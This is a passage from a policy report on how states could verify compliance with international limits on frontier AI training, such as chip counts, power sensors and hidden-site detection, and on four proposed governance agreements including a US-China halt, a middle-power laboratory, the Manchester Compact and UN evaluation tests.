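| Chips that prove their location by exchanging timed signals | 2–4 years |
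| Strong security built into new AI chips | 3–5 years |

The verification methods that could be ready soonest require the most access. A government could allow foreign inspectors to count its chips next year, or wait several years for chips that report their location remotely. Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often substitute for missing technology, although most of the methods they examine still need years of research.

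Baker and colleagues list research tasks but give no dates. The tasks include designing taps and sensors, building computers that both sides can trust, and detecting code written to mislead inspectors. Little money was available for such work. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware in 2025.

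The two reports also differ on how much inspectors can learn from a chip's general behaviour. Baker and colleagues think telling training apart from ordinary use is too crude to fully answer any of their four questions. Scher and Thiergart see promise in a physical restriction. Inspectors would confirm that each group of, say, 128 chips had only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' written questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would not need access to secret code, but the restriction could also slow permitted work with images or video.

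A third report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin School, reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion, that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. None of the three reports describes a system that governments could buy and install.

### Checking one declaration

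Suppose two states, A and B, agree to report every training run that uses more than 10 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. A declares a data centre with 20,000 chips. Over 90 days, these chips can provide 43.2 million chip-hours. A says it used 30 million to train a new model and 10 million to answer customers' requests, and that the chips were idle for the remaining 3.2 million.

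B's inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. Cameras help show that nobody has added or removed chips since the last visit. Power sensors give B a separate estimate of how heavily the chips were used. If A had reported many idle hours during which the chips drew full power, B would ask A to explain the discrepancy.

To let B check the training run itself, A seals a record of the work as it happens, so that it cannot rewrite the record later. B chooses sections at random, and the two states re-run them on computers that both guard. If one section in 20 were false, a check of 60 sections would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the test recognised every false section it examined. B would learn whether the sections matched the record but would not receive a copy of the model.

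The two states then add up the hours. If B can account for all but 2 million of the 43.2 million chip-hours, the site cannot have hosted an undeclared run above the 10-million limit. B would have to check all of A's sites together, because small unexplained amounts at each could exceed the limit when combined.

None of these checks would reveal a data centre that A had not declared. To find one, B would need sales records, intelligence and reports from A's own employees. If each source independently had a 50% chance of revealing a hidden site, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one of them would. In practice, they would sometimes fail for the same reason, for example if A kept both the sale and the project secret from almost everyone.

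Suppose state B finds that state A's companies bought 30,000 chips that appear at no declared site. The chips may be in storage, or A may be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state in B's position could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand a temporary pause at some sites or impose a partial penalty. B would have to learn the answer early enough to respond, or the checks would not deter A.

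A state checking a rival's compliance with AI rules would probably send its own officials to the rival's sites. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 verification mechanisms it examines in bilateral arms control agreements. Multilateral agreements more often use an international body, which might worry the inspected state less but would take longer to set up.

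### Prototypes in 2026

Researchers have since tested some of these methods. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a monitoring model only to recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained prohibited training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a longer test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds of their start.

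The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would therefore have to combine readings from many chips or investigate only persistent patterns. The AI model in the experiment was also tiny by frontier standards, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusted its methods to avoid detection.

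The monitor depends on accurate and complete recordings of permitted work. If the recordings are incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least alerts inspectors to a problem. If the operator has tampered with them, it may miss prohibited training without warning. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording as carefully as the later checks.

Kimpson summarises two other 2026 studies that trained detectors on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training from a chip's electrical current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% using the chips' own measurements. Both did worse against some unfamiliar disguises, and detection in Rahman and Tajdari's study fell to 43% in one case. Gargiulo and Kulp made up most of the drop in theirs by adding another test.

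Network taps are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device that records a cluster's traffic. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system of taps and re-running computations that rivals could add quickly to existing data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, classes the ones most needed for a treaty as still in research and development.

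### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Progress in AI is making hidden sites harder to find. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take 10,000 in about two years at the slower rate, or in about seven months at the faster one.

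Satellites become much less useful for detecting sites below about the power of 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can still detect most sites of that size if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but smaller sites look and consume electricity more like ordinary commercial buildings. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

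Sales records only partly help states check each other's compliance. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and one public catalogue of large data centres covers sites that house only 15% of the chips.

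Distributed training adds to the problem because it lets several smaller sites train one model. Barnett warns that smuggling and ordinary sales are also spreading chips to more places. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. If governments began tracking chips at the factory now, they would at least stop the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing.

Checks at known sites are improving, but hidden sites are becoming harder to find. A state that wants to cheat can train at a hidden site, so compliance with a limit on frontier training will probably become harder to verify overall unless governments start tracking chips soon. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later spread.

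### Military secrecy

Barnett expects that governments may exclude chips in sensitive military data centres from inspection. A rival could then not tell whether such a site was analysing satellite photographs or training a prohibited model, even if the government was complying. Inspections of civilian sites would prove less about a state's compliance as its armed forces bought more chips.

Nuclear arms control gives some reason to think rival states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But a missile inspector could count weapons without learning how to build one, while an inspector with access to the code in a military data centre might see a model that a rival could copy and use. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such information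 to that of nuclear weapons' locations.

Governments could begin with evidence that doesn't require entering a military site. Satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records could help to show that the site was too small for a large training run. If the site was large enough to train a frontier model, this evidence would not be enough, and the state running it would have to accept inspectors, switch off the chips under observation, or ask its rival to trust it.

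### Is the missing condition technology or political will?

Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify compliance. A government is unlikely to restrain its own companies if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same. The failed talks on biological weapons inspections give this view some support, because better verification methods would have weakened the American objections.

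Sceptics can point to New START, whose inspections worked well until the pandemic interrupted them and Russia then refused to let them resume. Scher and Thiergart openly assume strong political will, which they compare to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, but global. Baker and colleagues' plan also needs willing governments, which would have to declare their sites and allow devices to monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. These works can show that a method is technically plausible, but they are weak evidence that either country would accept it.

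Lack of political will is currently a larger obstacle to modest agreements than lack of technology. The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres using existing technology, but their published commitments on AI include no such exchange. A strict limit on training would require better technology as well as political will, particularly if it covered military sites. Technology can also reduce the political will required, because a leader who would never let foreign inspectors read secret code might accept a sealed power sensor.

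Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and having outside experts try to break the proposed systems. The two governments could start with a small civilian data centre that held no valuable models. They would learn which checks work and how much information each one reveals before either had to open a more important site.

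## Which proposed agreements on frontier AI could bind the leading states?

Only one of the four main proposals for frontier AI would legally limit what the United States and China may build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the two countries lead a worldwide halt to more capable AI, though they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes common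 tests of frontier models through the UN.

| | US-China halt | Middle-power laboratory | Manchester Compact | UN evaluation framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join first | the United States and China | enough middle powers to pay for frontier training | G20 members | UN members, with help from AI companies |
| What members give up | large training runs and some research | money, chips and some control over them | secrecy about risks and incidents | very little, because it is non-binding |
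| What they gain | assurance that rivals have stopped, supervised use of AI chips | guaranteed access to shared models | earlier warnings, help with testing | comparable tests, help with access to computing power |
| Who judges a breach | the United States and China, each with a veto | the members, by rules still to be written | not specified | nobody |
| What happens to outsiders | no AI chips, possible sanctions, sabotage or air strikes | no guaranteed access to the models | not specified | every state can take part |

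### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody knows how to control artificial superintelligence. They define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people use existing models. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the limits apply to the number of computing operations:

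| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | ban |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | no approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | the chips must be at a declared, monitored site within 120 days |

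The ban on new models would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. A technical body could allow larger training runs for safe purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small group of owners could not easily break the ban in secret. A site with 100,000 H100s could break it in under three hours, which is why inspectors would be permanently present at large sites.

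These limits would gradually lose their effect if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

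In Gan's model, an agreement fails because growing computing power lets a secret programme catch up faster. The research ban would help with this problem. The draft also lets the treaty's governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

The United States would give up its lead and China its chance to overtake. Each would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and their AI companies could no longer expect to sell much better models. A government would accept these terms only if it thought the danger was very large. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is enough reason to accept them.

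The American and Chinese governments are far from agreeing to binding limits on frontier AI. In September 2026, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with Xi's. Just before the two leaders met that month, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that observers doubted either government had the will to restrain the technology. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The understanding he reached with Xi in Shenzhen in November concerned military decisions and did not limit training.

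Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that they could start with smaller steps. The two countries would first make a joint declaration and set up secure channels between officials, as they have begun to do. Later, they would exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. This sequence makes the proposal more realistic but slower, and Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the harder verification will become.

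### A council with two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. The council would pay for the technical body, appoint its head and decide on short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. It could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties, which could only make recommendations. Brazil, for example, could join under one set of limits and later be bound by stricter ones it had never accepted.

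Two objections to letting a few powers set the rules apply to this draft, although neither was written in response to it. Camelli and de Mooij argue that rules left to "club arrangements" would reflect the power of a few AI actors and lack democratic legitimacy. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to have enough AI capability to prevent the United States or China from setting rules alone. The draft is more unequal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, since the nuclear powers cannot amend that treaty without the other members, but it is fairer in applying its limits on training to the United States and China as well.

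Scher and colleagues answer that the council "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement can work without the two countries, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. It could also add members that have significant power over AI, or invite other states to its discussions. Their argument is a good reason to give Washington and Beijing a veto over the limits, but not to deny the other parties a vote. Amendments could require the consent of both powers and a majority of the other parties, although that would be slower.

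The council must also agree unanimously to order a short-notice inspection or find a violation. The United States and China could jointly find any other state in violation, but each could block a finding against itself, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and letting them use their own intelligence agencies. If China discovered a secret American training run, it could restart its own programme or use force without the council's permission. So compliance between the two leading states would depend on quick detection and a credible response, as it did under New START.

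Taiwan is another complication because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly join a Beijing-led treaty as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Chips for members, threats for outsiders

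Members of the US-China agreement could buy AI chips as long as inspectors supervised their use. Non-members would normally get no AI chips and would need permission to buy other advanced chips, including phone processors. This is a strong club benefit, and unlike the United Arab Emirates' access to chips, it would require a state to accept limits on what it builds.

A state that still tried to build superintelligence would first face sanctions and similar pressure. If these failed or time was short, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Leaving the treaty would offer little protection, because a departing state would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

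As safeguards, the draft requires that force be a last resort and proportionate to the threat, and that the attacker publicly state what would make it stop. The council would review each attack, although the American or Chinese veto could again prevent a finding of misuse. Another clause makes mistakes more likely, because members would assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, even if its real purpose was, say, a better translation system.

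The legal basis for such attacks is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. States outside the treaty would not have consented to it, so it could not take away their right to defend themselves. If the target state had nuclear weapons, an air strike on a data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

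Scher and colleagues accept that such attacks risk escalation. They argue that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that written conditions make the use of force harder to abuse. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but note that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it works. Iran later debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq pursued a bomb after the 1981 raid, which are both reasons for caution.

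### A joint laboratory for middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues write for what they call "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. They leave the choice of founding members open, though most of the facilities they describe are in the EU. They argue that without a joint project, such countries must either depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind economically and militarily. The US government's hold on Anthropic's latest models in 2026 showed how such dependence could harm them.

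They claim that these countries can build frontier models by pooling three resources:

- **Computing power.** The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, so ten countries can share the cost of one model. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to computing facilities and plans five sites with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027.
- **Researchers.** Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
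- **Data.** Most training data is public, and members could share the cost of having experts label the rest.

The projected costs are within reach of a group of rich countries, at least for a single project:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

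But these figures leave out salaries, and leading companies may carry out several such projects a year. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. In October 2025, known AI clusters in the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100s, compared with 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The figure for researchers is also less encouraging than it looks, because it includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work for American companies, and nobody knows how many would return.

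Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would not have to match American spending. They point to China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which spent less and achieved results "below but comparable to" the frontier. This is stronger evidence that middle powers could stay near the frontier than that they could reach it. A model slightly behind the best could still be valuable to a government that wants one no foreign supplier can switch off.

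A more serious problem is that the partnership would need American-designed chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to these chips, and that replacing them would require a separate investment in chip production. The United States could therefore slow or stop the project with export controls. A partnership that included the Netherlands would have some leverage, because American chip designers depend on ASML's machines.

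The laboratory would not bind the United States or China. Its members would promise to contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave. Members would then have a reason to keep their promises, because they could lose access if they stopped contributing. Outsiders would face no penalty, and some could join as research partners.

A third frontier developer could also make a race harder to stop, because any later agreement on limits would need its consent too. Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite, arguing that researchers would prefer to work on a responsible project, so companies would have to improve their own practices to compete for those researchers. But they urge governments to act fast before the opportunity closes, and a rushed laboratory would face the same temptation to cut corners as its rivals.

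The US-China halt would make the partnership's main activity illegal, because a $1 billion training run at its laboratory would exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations many times over. Scher and colleagues would allow work on more advanced AI to resume, perhaps through a single, globally monitored project, only once the main dangers had been resolved.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He wants G20 members to agree on four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office describes them only in general terms, and each would need more detail before one government could hold another to it:

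| Guardrail | What governments would still have to agree |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | a test of whether they can really stop a given model |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | what counts as an incident, and the deadline for reporting it |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | who the experts are, and whether they can see unreleased models |
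| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | which uses to prevent, and how |

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which may fill some of these gaps. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This would most help governments without their own specialists, whereas the United States already has an institute that tests models.

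The first guardrail may be the hardest to put into practice. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the compact required such proof, developers could not release more powerful models until they had it, but if it only required their best efforts, they could carry on much as they do now.

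The disclosure guardrail would be easier to define precisely. A British cyber security bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. G20 members could set a similar deadline for AI incidents without first working out how to control advanced AI.

The main obstacle to a G20 agreement on AI is the need for consensus, because the US president opposes global regulation of AI and the G20's own Carolina Principles favour national policies. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham's response is to present Britain as an honest broker. Britain has a useful precedent in the Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed. But China may doubt Britain's neutrality, because Britain was one of the first countries to sign the American-led Pax Silica and declined to endorse the 2025 Paris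 statement, which China supported.

Critics can also ask why Britain is not regulating AI at home first. Two days after Burnham's appearance, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Burnham's argument that nations must act together makes sense for a danger that crosses borders, but a British law could bind Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and show other governments what the guardrails mean in practice.

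The announcement contains no penalties, no conditions for membership and no procedure for judging a breach. Unless the G20 adds these, the compact will be another political declaration. It could still be useful if members agreed on precise reporting rules, because journalists and other governments could then point to a specific incident that a developer had concealed.

### Common tests through the United Nations

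Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want UN members to combine scattered AI initiatives in a single Global AI Governance Roadmap. It would have six annexes, on subjects from election disinformation to the use of AI by public authorities. The annex most relevant to frontier AI would set up a common framework for evaluating models. Regulators and the UN's scientific panel would agree on risk categories, testing methods and what developers must disclose.

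Under one proposal, states would spend six months agreeing on priorities, a year discussing expert papers and another six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly. At the pace the scientific panel reported, the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle would grow between 11- and 64-fold over those 24 months, so the framework would need a way to update its tests quickly.

The United States and China would give up little, since the annexes would be frameworks, not binding obligations. Developers could gain if regulators recognised each other's documentation and tests, because they would not have to repeat the work in every market. Poorer countries would gain more from another annex, which proposes shared computing power, data in more languages and a voluntary fund. These benefits could give them a reason to support the safety work, although they would not depend on whether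 a state complied with it.

A practical objection is that the UN cannot make companies hand over their models. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that access to safety data depends on developers' cooperation, and want companies to take an active part in the process. But a company with a poor safety record would have the most reason to stay away, and the UN would have no way to penalize it for doing so. The UN has also given the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget.

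Under the plan, the scientific panel would also recommend benchmarks for developing models responsibly and advise on safety thresholds. The panel's co-chairs have since ruled out policy recommendations, so the panel could compare testing methods, but governments would have to decide which results are unacceptable.

Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster than the UN on technical standards. They argue for the UN because it includes the many countries that would have to live with the rules. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to figures they cite from the UN's telecommunications agency. A test that these countries helped write might cover dangers that American and Chinese developers overlook, such as a model whose safeguards fail in Swahili.

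### Tests that lead to action

The Manchester Compact and the UN framework could support each other. The UN could use the standards from Britain's institute as a first draft and add the views of countries outside the G20. Common tests would also help the United States and China if they ever negotiated limits, because they would already have a shared way to describe what a model can do.

Neither plan commits a government to act when a model fails a test. If an independent expert found that people could not reliably shut down a new model, its developer could publish the result, promise to do better and release the model anyway. Governments could close this gap without accepting a general halt by agreeing in advance which results would require a developer to pause. Such a commitment would not constrain the United States or China until one of their own models failed. That country's government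 would then have to enforce the pause despite pressure from the company and fear that the other country would not stop.
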